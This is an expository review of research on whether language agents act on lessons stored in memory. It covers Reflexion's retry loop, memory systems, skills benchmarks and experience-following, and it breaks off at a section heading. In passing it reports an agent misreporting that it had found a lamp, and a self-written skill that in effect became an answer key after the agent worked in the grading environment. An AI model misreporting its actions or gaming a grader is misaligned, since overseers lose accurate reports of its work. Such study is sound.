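# Whether language agents act on the lessons stored in their memory

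## How an agent stores a lesson and meets it again

A language agent is a program in which a large language model, called the backbone model, chooses each action, such as clicking a link, running a command or opening a drawer in a simulated bedroom. The program carries out the action, returns the result to the model as text and asks for the next action. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while the agent works. By default, then, an agent that fails a task has no record of the failure when it starts the same task again.

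Many developers therefore give the agent a written memory. After a task, a model writes down what went right or wrong. The program saves the note and places it in the prompt when the same or a similar task comes up. Researchers who have tested whether agents act on these notes disagree about how far they do.

*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as the goal, a step as one action plus the environment's response, and a trial as one complete run at the task. In its running example, an agent plans a three-day trip to Beijing for a user named Alice and, a week later, recommends her a film. When the agent puts the sights in order, it relies on the times of flights it booked two steps earlier. This is memory in the narrow sense, confined to a single trial. When it proposes a film for nine in the evening, it relies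 on what it learned about Alice's habits in earlier tasks, which is memory in a broader sense. Lessons belong to this broader kind because they have to carry over from one attempt to another. The step-by-step record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in an attempt is called its trajectory.

### One household task, two attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a log in which an agent stores a lesson and later meets it again. The agent is in a text simulation of a bedroom with two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe and a few other places to look. It must examine a mug with a desk lamp, which means holding the mug and switching the lamp on.

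On its first attempt, the agent looks for the mug before the lamp, starting with the drawers. It finds a keychain in drawer 6, then a mug and a desk lamp on desk 1, among other items. It takes the mug and then plans a search for a lamp, although the lamp was on the list it had just received. It tries to go to desk 1, where it is presumably already standing, and nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, where the simulation lists an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, but no lamp. The agent writes that it has now found the lamp and tries twice to switch it on, but gets no response, and the attempt fails.

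The only feedback is that the attempt failed. From this and the trajectory, the agent writes a reflection, which is a lesson for its next attempt. It attributes the failure to the order of its search and concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It adds that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it will go there next time. The program stores this paragraph. Retrieval is simple here because the agent is retrying the same task, so the program pastes the paragraph into the prompt. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds in three actions.

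The log doesn't fit well with Shinn and colleagues' account, in which the agent recognised its inefficient plan and corrected it. On the successful attempt, the agent still picks up the mug before it touches the lamp, the order it had called a mistake in its reflection. The first attempt went wrong because the agent overlooked a lamp in front of it and then wrote that it had found one on a desk that had none. Neither error appears in the reflection. The useful part of the reflection seems to be an incidental fact, the lamp's location. But without a comparison run, nobody can rule out that a fresh attempt would have started at desk 1 by luck.

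### The Reflexion procedure

The method that produced the log, also called Reflexion, divides the work among three roles. Language models with different instructions can fill all three, though simple rules can do the scoring instead.

1. The Actor attempts the task. Its prompt holds the task, typically a few worked examples and whatever the memory contains, which at first is nothing. The result is a trajectory, τ₀.
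2. The Evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, r₀, often just pass or fail.
3. If the score is a pass, the loop stops. Otherwise the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a short text, sr₀, about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The program appends that text to the memory. The memory has a maximum size, usually one to three reflections, so that the prompt does not outgrow what the model can read.
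5. The environment resets, and the Actor tries again with the reflections in its prompt.

Shinn and colleagues compare the reflection to a gradient, the signal that determines the direction in which ordinary training adjusts a model's weights. Reflexion leaves the weights unchanged and relies on the text to change the agent's behavior. Step 3 is the hard part, because the model must turn a single pass-or-fail signal into an explanation of which action, out of perhaps thirty, caused the failure. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

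The Evaluator works very differently across types of task, which affects how far the reflections can be trusted. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues compare the agent's answer with the correct one, so the agent reflects only on real failures. In the household simulation, the environment gives no signal until the task is complete. There they use a hand-written rule under which the agent reflects if it has repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. They also try a language model as the judge. For programming, the model writes up to six of its own tests and runs its code against them. If one of those tests is wrong, correct code fails it, and the agent then writes a reflection about a mistake it didn't make.

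The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version for household devices that keeps at most three reflections and discards the oldest first. Its Evaluator scores the agent after every action instead of at the end of the attempt.

### Trajectories and lessons

Reflexion's notes help an agent retry the same task. Other systems reuse text across different tasks, so their designers have to decide what is worth keeping. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stored experience. Raw experience consists of trajectories from successful attempts, which the agent can consult or replay as examples. Condensed experience, or "lessons" in plainer terms, consists of short texts, such as rules, warnings, plans and summaries, distilled from both successes and failures.

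In one of their examples, the raw item is a worked question about which of two men died first, complete with the two encyclopedia searches, the text each search returned and the final answer. The condensed item is advice to narrow the query with a role or a relationship if a search keeps returning unrelated results. An agent could imitate the raw item nearly line by line, but to use the advice it has to notice that its searches keep returning unrelated results and work out which role or relationship to add.

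Zhao and colleagues write the dependence of the agent's output on its memory as

$$y = \pi_{\theta}\big([x;\, M^{\text{raw}}(x);\, M^{\text{cond}}(x)]\big)$$

Here *x* is the text of the new task. *M* is the whole store of experience, and *M*(*x*) is the part that retrieval selects for this task. Superscripts mark the raw and the condensed items, and some systems may lack one kind or the other. The semicolons mean that the program joins the pieces into one prompt. π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns a prompt into an output, and θ is the backbone model's weights, which stay fixed. *y* is the model's output, such as a thought, an action or an answer.

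In the formula, memory can affect the agent only through the prompt, but the formula doesn't show whether memory has any effect. A function's output need not depend on every input. For example, *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* does not depend on *b*. Similarly, a model's output may not depend on a paragraph of advice in its prompt.

Five memory systems recur in this research:

- ExpeL, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, stores both, and gives the agent its full list of lessons together with the successful trajectories most similar to the new task.
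- Dynamic Cheatsheet, by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, stores mainly lessons (strategies, solution sketches, snippets of code), while a variant called DC-RS also keeps past questions with the model's answers and so holds both.
- ReasoningBank, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gives the agent lessons only, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
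- G-Memory, which *G-Memory* (2025) presents as a shared memory for teams of agents, supplies both general insights and condensed trajectories of past collaborations.
- Agent Workflow Memory, by Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, falls between the two kinds, because it stores routines whose steps come from successful trajectories but whose particulars have given way to placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name.

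The systems also differ in how they guard against bad lessons. ExpeL gathers experience with Reflexion, then has a model compare failed and successful attempts at the same task and edit a running list of insights. Each new insight starts with a count of two, which later comparisons can raise or lower, and ExpeL deletes the insight when its count reaches zero. ReasoningBank has a language model judge whether each attempt succeeded, without access to the right answer, and adds the resulting lessons to the store. Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator, the model that updates the notes, also lacks the right answers, although it can revise or delete earlier notes. Both systems can therefore store a lesson from a misjudged attempt with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

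Selection usually works by similarity. A separate model converts each task description into a list of numbers, and the program picks the stored items whose numbers are closest to those of the new task. Suzgun and colleagues retrieved the three closest past examples and found little gain from retrieving five or seven. This procedure finds experience from similar tasks, but that experience may be wrong or unhelpful. ExpeL avoids selecting among its lessons by including all of them every time, which makes the prompt longer.

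Some memories, including ExpeL's, stay fixed once the agent begins its test tasks, while the other four can grow as the agent works. In a growing memory, an early item can shape the attempt that produces a later one. In a benign example from Wang and colleagues, an agent had stored a routine for finding a place by its name on a map site. It used that routine while solving a harder task, and from that attempt derived a longer routine for looking up the place's zip code.

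### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a small set of standard tests.

- ALFWorld is the text simulation of household chores that contains the mug and the lamp; Shinn and colleagues use 134 of its tasks, of six types.
- WebShop simulates an online shop with more than a million real products, where the agent must buy an item that matches a written request.
- ScienceWorld is a text simulation in which the agent carries out elementary-school science experiments.
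- WebArena sets 812 tasks on five realistic websites, among them a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects.
- AppWorld is a simulated world of everyday apps and people, in which the agent gets things done by writing code.
- HotpotQA asks questions that require the agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions that match a written description, and runs tests to check them.
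- ARC-AGI, in its first two versions, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

How much a lesson can matter depends on the test. In ALFWorld, a note can hold a fact the model could not have learned in training, such as where the lamp is in a particular room, while a HotpotQA question may concern something the backbone model already learned in training.

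### Four points at which a lesson can fail

A lesson from a failed attempt can fail to improve a later one at four points. It may be written incorrectly. It may be correct but not retrieved. The program may retrieve it, but the agent may not act on it. Or the agent may act on it and still get the same outcome.

The mug task illustrates each of these failures, though only the first actually happened. The agent's reflection wrongly blamed the failed attempt on search order, and nothing later in the loop would have corrected it. If the agent had failed three more times, the note with the lamp's location could have dropped out of a memory with room for three. In a larger store, a similarity search might have returned notes about other lamps in other rooms. Even with the right note in its prompt, the agent might still have begun with drawer 1. That would be a failure of uptake, which is the effect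 of a retrieved item on the agent's reasoning or actions, as distinct from its presence in the prompt. Finally, the agent might have gone straight to desk 1 as advised but failed because it put the mug down before switching on the lamp.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar chain of preservation, access, utilisation and behavioural effect. The first step checks only whether a record survives in storage, so a false lesson passes if it is stored intact. Whether the lesson was correct when the agent wrote it must be checked separately. The paper also hypothesises that the least reliable link limits the whole chain, so improving an earlier link may not improve the result. A larger store can even make the result worse, because more lessons survive and each competes with more of the others for a place in the prompt.

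If an agent with a memory succeeds no more often than one without, the cause could lie at any of the four points, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. The right fix depends on the point, since better retrieval won't help an agent that ignores what it retrieves.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who report that an agent "learned from its mistakes" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that memory improved the agent's results, that the content of the lesson changed its behaviour, or that the lesson accurately describes what changed its behaviour.

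Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with a lesson in its prompt, 60% with scrambled text in the lesson's place, and 45% with neither. The gap between 60% and 45% supports the claim that this memory set-up improves results. But since scrambled text works just as well, the success rates give no evidence that the lesson's content contributed to the improvement. The heading above the text might make the model more careful, or the longer prompt might lead it to take more steps, but these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

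The tie doesn't prove that the content had no effect, either. Two conditions can both reach 60% by solving different tasks or by taking different routes through the same ones. A real difference in success rates could also go undetected. With 100 tasks in each condition and independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two rates near 60% is about 14 percentage points either way. To find out whether content changes behaviour, an experimenter has to alter the content and look at the agent's actions as well as its score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues define experience faithfulness as the degree to which an agent's behaviour depends causally on the experience it receives.

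If the invented numbers instead showed success dropping to 45% when the text was scrambled, the content would clearly matter, but the lesson might still misdescribe why it works. The mug reflection contains both a diagnosis about search order and the lamp's location, and scrambling the whole paragraph would destroy both. To separate their effects, an experimenter would delete the diagnosis, keep the location and rerun the task, then do the reverse.

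## Comparisons of agents with and without stored lessons

The simplest test of a memory is to run the same agent on the same tasks with the memory on and off, and compare the success rates. If the backbone model, tools and tasks stay the same, a reliable difference must come from something the memory added.

The difficulty is that a memory brings several things at once. An agent that retries a task with a reflection in its prompt gets an extra attempt, the news that its first attempt failed, more text to work from, and some advice. Any of these could raise its score, and the extra attempt alone can account for a lot. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in *k* attempts with probability

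$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would reach 75% after two attempts without any memory. Real attempts are less independent because the agent fails some tasks every time. Still, a fair comparison should give the agent without memory the same number of attempts.

### Reflexion's own ablations

In ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues gave both agents extra attempts. When a rule flagged a failure, the baseline agent restarted the task without reflecting. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. The agent with reflections kept improving over 12 rounds and finished 130 of the 134 tasks, 22 percentage points ahead of the baseline. Extra attempts can't explain that gap, because both agents had them. Simply knowing that an earlier attempt had failed still could, since the baseline's prompt presumably didn't mention the failure.

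The coding experiment in Reflexion comes closer to isolating the effect of reflection. In this ablation, the experimenters removed one component at a time and measured how the score changed. They tested GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated from Python into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% when it answered once, without tests or reflections, and 68% with the full Reflexion loop. When it wrote tests, saw which ones failed and tried again without reflecting, it still solved 60%. In this experiment, retrying with test results improved the score only when the agent also put into words what had gone wrong.

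The eight-point difference is the paper's best evidence that the reflection matters, but it is weak evidence because it amounts to only four of the 50 problems. If the two runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points either way, though pairing the runs by problem could narrow it. The coding agent also kept only one reflection at a time and used it on the very next attempt. The gain may therefore come from reasoning about a failure just before trying again, which is different from retrieving a note weeks later.

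In the remaining condition, the agent had reflections but no tests, and accuracy fell to 52%. The reflections still changed its behaviour, but without tests it couldn't tell whether its code already worked, so it kept editing. According to Shinn and colleagues, some of the edits were harmful.

Shinn and colleagues used HotpotQA to test whether a reflection adds anything to the raw record of a failure. They gave the model 100 questions along with the relevant Wikipedia text. One version of the agent also had its most recent trajectory in the prompt, and another had the trajectory plus a reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised the score by 8 points over the trajectory alone. Retrying by itself seems to have helped little, since the baseline agents never solved a question they had missed the first time, even at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run. However, the scoring favors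 every version that retries, because the agent retried only wrong answers and so could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on 100 WebShop shopping requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving. They report that its reflections were unhelpful and suggest that the task requires more varied exploration than the method produces. The flat success curve could not establish this, because it would have looked the same if the reflections had kept the agent on a bad course. Experimenters can check for that possibility by wiping the memory partway through a stuck run.

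Other parts of the loop can also affect the result. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1% against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. The lower score was due to the model's own tests. Code that passed all of them was still wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped too early. With a weaker model, starchat-beta, Reflexion made no difference on HumanEval (26% either way). All these figures date from 2023, and the sizes of the effects may be different for current models.

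### A bare notice of error

The ALFWorld experiment had no control agent that was told only that it had failed. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) included one. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten sets covering subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. For every question a model missed, it was given its solution and the correct answer and wrote a reflection with several parts. A program blanked out the answer letters and answer text in the reflection, and the model then tried the question again.

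On its second try, the model in the "Retry" condition read only that its earlier answer had been wrong. In other conditions it read keywords for the type of error, general advice, step-by-step instructions, an explanation of the error or a worked solution, and in the "Composite" condition it read all of these. The table gives each model's final percentage correct on all 1,000 questions.

| Model | First answer | Notice only | General advice | Everything |
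|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 94.7 |
| Command R+ | 64.1 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 61.7 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.6 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6 | 48.1 | 59.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 42.7 |
| Mistral Large | 72.3 | 76.9 | 80.2 | 89.6 |

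Averaged over the nine models, scores rose by 7.6 points with the bare notice, 9.6 with general advice and 17.6 with everything together. General advice is the condition most like a lesson that an agent would store for use on other tasks, but the bare notice alone produced about four-fifths of the same gain. Only Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large gained over two points more from general advice than from the notice.

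The fuller reflections did better, but the model wrote them with access to the correct answer, which agents in use rarely have. Renze and Guven acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions leak information about that answer even after it is blanked out. GPT-4 reached 92.5% with a worked solution and 97.1% when the program left the answers in.

Even the gain from the bare notice is hard to interpret. As on HotpotQA, the models retried only the questions they had missed, so scores could not fall. Renze and Guven call every improvement statistically significant, but their test compares the number of answers that turned right with the number that turned wrong, and the second number was zero by design. GPT-4 missed 214 questions and recovered 41 of them after the notice and 54 after general advice. If each question had four options, random guessing would have recovered more than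 50. Renze and Guven leave open whether the notice makes a model more careful or just makes it give its second choice, and these numbers fit the second possibility at least as well. They also note that the questions involve a single step, with no environment to act in.

### Lessons from one task used on another

An agent that carries lessons from one task to the next doesn't need to attempt any task twice, so a second try can be ruled out as the cause of any improvement. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent. A model read each finished web trajectory and wrote two kinds of note: descriptions of pages, with their addresses and likely uses, and general routines, such as how to reach a forum by name. Before each new task, the model picked up to five notes of each kind to include in the prompt.

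With GPT-4o as the agent's model, success on WebArena rose from 24.3% without the notes to 36.7% with them. On VisualWebArena, a related test in which many tasks involve images, it rose from 26.2% to 31.9%. The agent isn't told when it fails the current task, so these gains are better evidence for the notes than gains in a retry experiment would be. However, the notes contain both page addresses, which let the agent skip several clicks, and routines, which it has to adapt, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The notes behind the 36.7% figure also came partly from human demonstrations on separate training tasks. An agent that learned only from its own runs reached 33.2%.

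RetroAgent, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, introduce, goes further and trains the model's weights while it accumulates lessons. After each attempt the model writes a lesson and estimates how much of the task it completed, a number φ between 0 and 1. The program compares φ with Φ, the best average success rate so far on that task, and pays the surplus as an extra reward:

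$$R^{\text{int}} = \max(\varphi - \Phi,\ 0)$$

An agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it can still earn some reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The model makes some of its training attempts with a retrieved lesson in the prompt and others without one. The program chooses the lesson based on its similarity to the task and its past usefulness, with a bonus for lessons it has seldom tried.

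Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained RetroAgent from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. RetroAgent scored 18.3 points higher on ALFWorld and 15.4 points higher on WebShop, the test on which Reflexion had made no progress. The WebShop lead cannot be attributed to written lessons alone, because RetroAgent differs from GRPO in its reward as well as its memory, and both methods change the weights.

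### Curated and self-written skills

The largest recent on/off comparison concerns skills, which are folders of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts attached. A good skill looks much like a well-written lesson, except that a person usually writes it. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks from eight fields and ran them with and without skills that people had written and vetted. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools, and ran each task three times in each condition. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

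Some of the individual gains are hard to attribute to extra text alone. In one task, agents had to use streamflow data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill specifies the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls to fit it. With the skill, success rose to 68.5%, and many of the agents applied the method correctly, which suggests that the skill's content led to the improvement.

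The average gain would probably be smaller on tasks chosen without regard to whether skills helped. Li and colleagues asked contributors for tasks that were much easier with skills, and they rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions. They also concede that some of the gain could come from the longer prompt, and they call for controls with random or irrelevant text of the same length. The longest documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for the most compact, which is evidence against length as the main cause. But only five tasks had documentation that long, and they were not the same tasks as those with compact documentation.

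Li and colleagues added a condition for three coding agents in which each agent wrote its own skills. One session read the task and wrote instructions without solving it, then a fresh session tried to solve the task with only those instructions to help. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
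| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

A natural reading is that models write bad instructions and then follow them. The logs support this only in part. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, chosen for their extreme results, and found several different failures behind the same fall in the score:

- In 10 of 12 runs that they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills it had, so the text can't have caused either the passes or the failures.
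- In a Claude Code run on a file-conversion task, the writing session used up the run before the solving session could produce anything. The writer had already made a correct file, but it left the file in a temporary folder because its instructions told it not to solve the task.
- In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill insisted that the coordinates were in millimetres. Both solving runs used its script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warns against exactly this assumption. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well.)

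The agent that wrote the most clearly successful self-written skill had worked in the environment where grading took place, and the skill was in effect an answer key. A score 8 to 12 points below the baseline reflects both skills that agents never read and skills that led agents into error when they followed them. Repairing the system would require knowing how common each problem is, which can't be estimated from runs chosen because they were extreme.

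This condition also differs from a lesson memory. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent writes these skills after seeing the task and uses them at once, so nothing tests whether they would help on a later task. The skills also do not come from a failed attempt. The size of the deficit has changed between editions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier edition with 86 tasks, in which agents with self-written skills scored on average only 1.3 points lower than agents without skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) lists later changes to the task set and to some tasks' instructions, skills and environments, and warns against comparing scores across versions. The change from 1.3 points to around 10 is therefore not evidence that models have become worse at writing skills.

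### Instructions that agents follow without succeeding more often

A null result in an on/off comparison is not enough to conclude that agents ignore the text, as research on AGENTS.md files shows. Developers put these files in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, to tell coding agents how the project is laid out and which tools to use. The files differ from lessons because a developer or a model writes them in advance, but both reach the agent as text in the prompt.

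*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of a coding agent and a model, with and without context files such as AGENTS.md. It used 300 established bug-fixing tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written their own files. Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points on the new ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones (p = 0.038). Model-written files also raised the cost of a task by 20% or more on average.

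The agents nevertheless did much of what the files told them to do. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the commands in each run and found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents used tools specific to one repository 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. Part of this difference could reflect the repositories, because a project whose file mentions uv is probably built around uv. But the comparison of runs with and without files also suggests that agents followed the instructions, because they ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the project's own tools more when a file was present.

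Most of the model-written files included an overview of the repository, but these overviews don't seem to have helped agents find the right code sooner. Agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with the files as without them, and GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more, partly because it searched for the AGENTS.md file and reread it when the text was already in its prompt.

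Keeping a context file's text out of the prompt doesn't fully create an "off" condition if the agent can open the file in the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the developers' files for their condition without a context file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares putting the full file in the prompt with giving the agent a hint that directs it to pages it can look up. The experimenters remove the repository's own copy in every condition, so the agent sees only what they supply. For all but one repository, though, the pages hold a broader, automatically generated wiki instead of the file's text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the content.

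Agents can follow instructions without succeeding more often for several reasons. The instructions may concern something the tests don't measure, such as a project's preferred tools or style. Following them may also add work. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that it does, because GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning text on the established tasks when it had a model-written file. The agents may already have known enough without the files, since all the projects were in Python, which is common in training data. And with only one run per task, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The success rates don't show which of these explanations is right. Without the command counts, they would also have been consistent with agents ignoring the files.

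## Measurements of how closely agents copy retrieved past runs

When an agent's prompt contains a complete past run, an experimenter can compare the agent's new output with the old one. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* for agents that keep a growing store of runs. They found that the more a new task resembled the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the record's output. They call this tendency experience-following.

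The records in this study are raw experience rather than written lessons. Each pairs a past task with an output for it, such as a piece of code.

The revised version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and some of its results differ from those in the 2025 preprint. The tables below use the revised scores, as given in *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (Ida, 2026), a set of Japanese reading-group slides. Details such as the number of stored records come from the preprint.

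### The agents and the similarity scores

The preprint covers three agents, and the revised paper adds a synthetic fourth. Most runs use GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model.

- The medical agent, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It starts with 100 records, retrieves four for each task and works through 2,392 questions.
- The driving agent, AgentDriver, plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It starts with 180 records, retrieves only one at a time and plans for 2,000 scenes. A plan succeeds if its average distance from the path in the driving data is below 2.5.
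- The network agent reads measurements of traffic between internet-connected devices and names the type of attack, if any. It starts with 100 records and retrieves three for each of 1,200 cases.
- RegAgent, the synthetic one, receives a list of numbers *x* and must predict *y* = *w*·*x*, a weighted sum whose weights *w* it never sees. It retrieves six records, and an answer within 1 of the true value counts as a success.

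Input similarity measures how close the new task is to the retrieved one. For the medical agent, it is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the new question and those of the questions in the four retrieved records. For the driving agent, it depends on the distance between the two situations, including the car's state, goal and recent path. For the network agent, it depends on the average relative difference between the two sets of traffic measurements.

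Output similarity has a different definition for each agent too. Xiong and colleagues ran the medical agent's code through a plagiarism detector, which compared it with the code in the closest record. For the network agent they compared numerical representations of the answers. For the driving agent they used

$$s = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2\right), \qquad \gamma = 1$$

which is 1 for two identical paths and approaches 0 as they move apart. There is a problem with this last score. In the main text of the preprint, output similarity compares the agent's output with the retrieved record. In the appendix, though, *v*₁ is the path that the agent planned and *v*₂ is the correct path for the scene. If the appendix is accurate, the driving score measures how well the agent drove and says nothing about copying.

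### Four policies for storing runs

Each agent worked through its tasks in sequence, and after each task a storage policy determined whether the new run was added to memory. The fixed policy added nothing, so the agent had only its initial records. The second policy added every run. The third added a run if a language model judged it successful. The fourth, strict policy added a run only if its output matched the known correct answer or came close enough. Xiong and colleagues call the strict policy "human evaluation", but it used an answer key instead of a human judge. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) for the paper, they state that they used no human annotators.

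The revised paper tests three automatic filters: GPT-4o-mini, the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and a GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on 300 runs labelled right or wrong. For RegAgent, error limits of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 replace the three models, and the strict limit is 1. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Storage policy | Medical | Driving | Network | RegAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.75 | 40.11 | 71.50 | 67.53 |
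| Store everything | 13.05 | 32.32 | 59.90 | 55.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini filter | 26.19 | 36.92 | 74.00 | 63.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini filter | 32.21 | 40.01 | 68.80 | 65.78 |
| Fine-tuned filter | 34.66 | 47.37 | 79.50 | 67.35 |
| Strict filter | 38.50 | 51.00 | 85.40 | 70.95 |

In the preprint, which had one automatic filter per agent, the medical agent scored 16.89% with fixed memory, 13.04% when it stored everything, 31.35% with the automatic filter and 38.86% with the strict one. The driving agent scored 40.53%, 32.48%, 37.03% and 50.94%, in the same order. These scores are close to the revised ones, except for the medical agent's score with the automatic filter. The network agent's four scores in the preprint all lay between 60.00% and 63.33%, so the policy hardly mattered, but in the revised paper storing everything lowers its score by nearly 12 points. The network test presumably changed between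 the versions.

If the agents ignored their records, the rows would differ only by chance. The driving scores for fixed memory and storing everything differ by 7.8 points, and the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 3 points if the 2,000 scenes were independent. They aren't quite independent, because early records affect later plans. The number of records can't explain the differences either. In the preprint, the automatic and strict filters left the driving agent with almost the same number of records (1,161 and 1,178), but its success rates were 14 points apart.

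The strict filter needs the answer key, which makes its lead over the fixed memory less impressive. With the filter, the medical agent had 1,012 records by the end of the preprint's run, nearly all with verified answers, compared with 100 in the fixed memory. A deployed agent would rarely have so many verified examples.

The medical agent's results also suggest that bad records do not always make an agent worse. In the preprint, the automatic filter kept a run when the model signaled that it had finished the task. It added about 1,780 new runs to memory, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records must have contained wrong answers. The agent still scored almost twice as high as it did with a small memory of correct runs. One possible reason is that a program with a wrong final answer can still query the right tables in the right way, and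 the agent may reuse those parts. The filter would also tend to keep out runs that crashed or never finished.

### Similar tasks have similar answers

The policy comparison is evidence that records affect success. The claim that agents copy the records rests largely on the correlation between input and output similarity, but that correlation could exist simply because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

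RegAgent shows this most clearly. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

$$|w \cdot x - w \cdot x'| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The right side is the distance between the inputs multiplied by a constant, so as two inputs get closer, their correct answers have to get closer too. An agent that answered everything correctly without ever looking at its memory would therefore appear to copy the retrieved outputs, most of all when the inputs were closest.

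Wrong answers can match for a similar reason. Under every policy except the fixed one, the same model wrote both the new output and most of the records, and a model tends to approach similar questions in similar ways. GPT-4o-mini might write nearly the same program, with the same bug, for two similar medical questions, even if it wrote the second program without seeing the first.

Xiong and colleagues' main graphs plot running averages over the sequence of tasks, which makes the relationship between input and output similarity harder to interpret. As a memory grows, the closest record it holds tends to be more like the new task, so average input similarity rises during the run. Average output similarity can rise with it for either of the reasons above. The fixed memory shows low similarity on both measures, but it isn't a clean comparison, because its records are less similar to the new tasks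 and did not come from the agent's own runs in the test.

Ida notes that the correlation is stronger with model-based filters than with the strict filter. He wonders whether this comes from a loop in which the filter model approves certain runs, the agent imitates them, and the model approves the imitations too. Shared correct answers can't easily explain the pattern, since the model-based filters let in more wrong answers. But a model that repeats its own mistakes even without memory could produce the same pattern.

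The revised paper's abstract still states that similarity between inputs often "results in" similar outputs. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents*, a summary from a co-author's institute, more cautiously calls experience-following a correlation. To isolate copying, an experimenter could run the same model on the same task with an empty memory, then score its output for similarity to the record it would otherwise have retrieved. Only similarity above that baseline score could be due to the record.

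### Changing the stored outputs

Better evidence comes from two experiments in which Xiong and colleagues changed what the records contained. Both used the driving agent.

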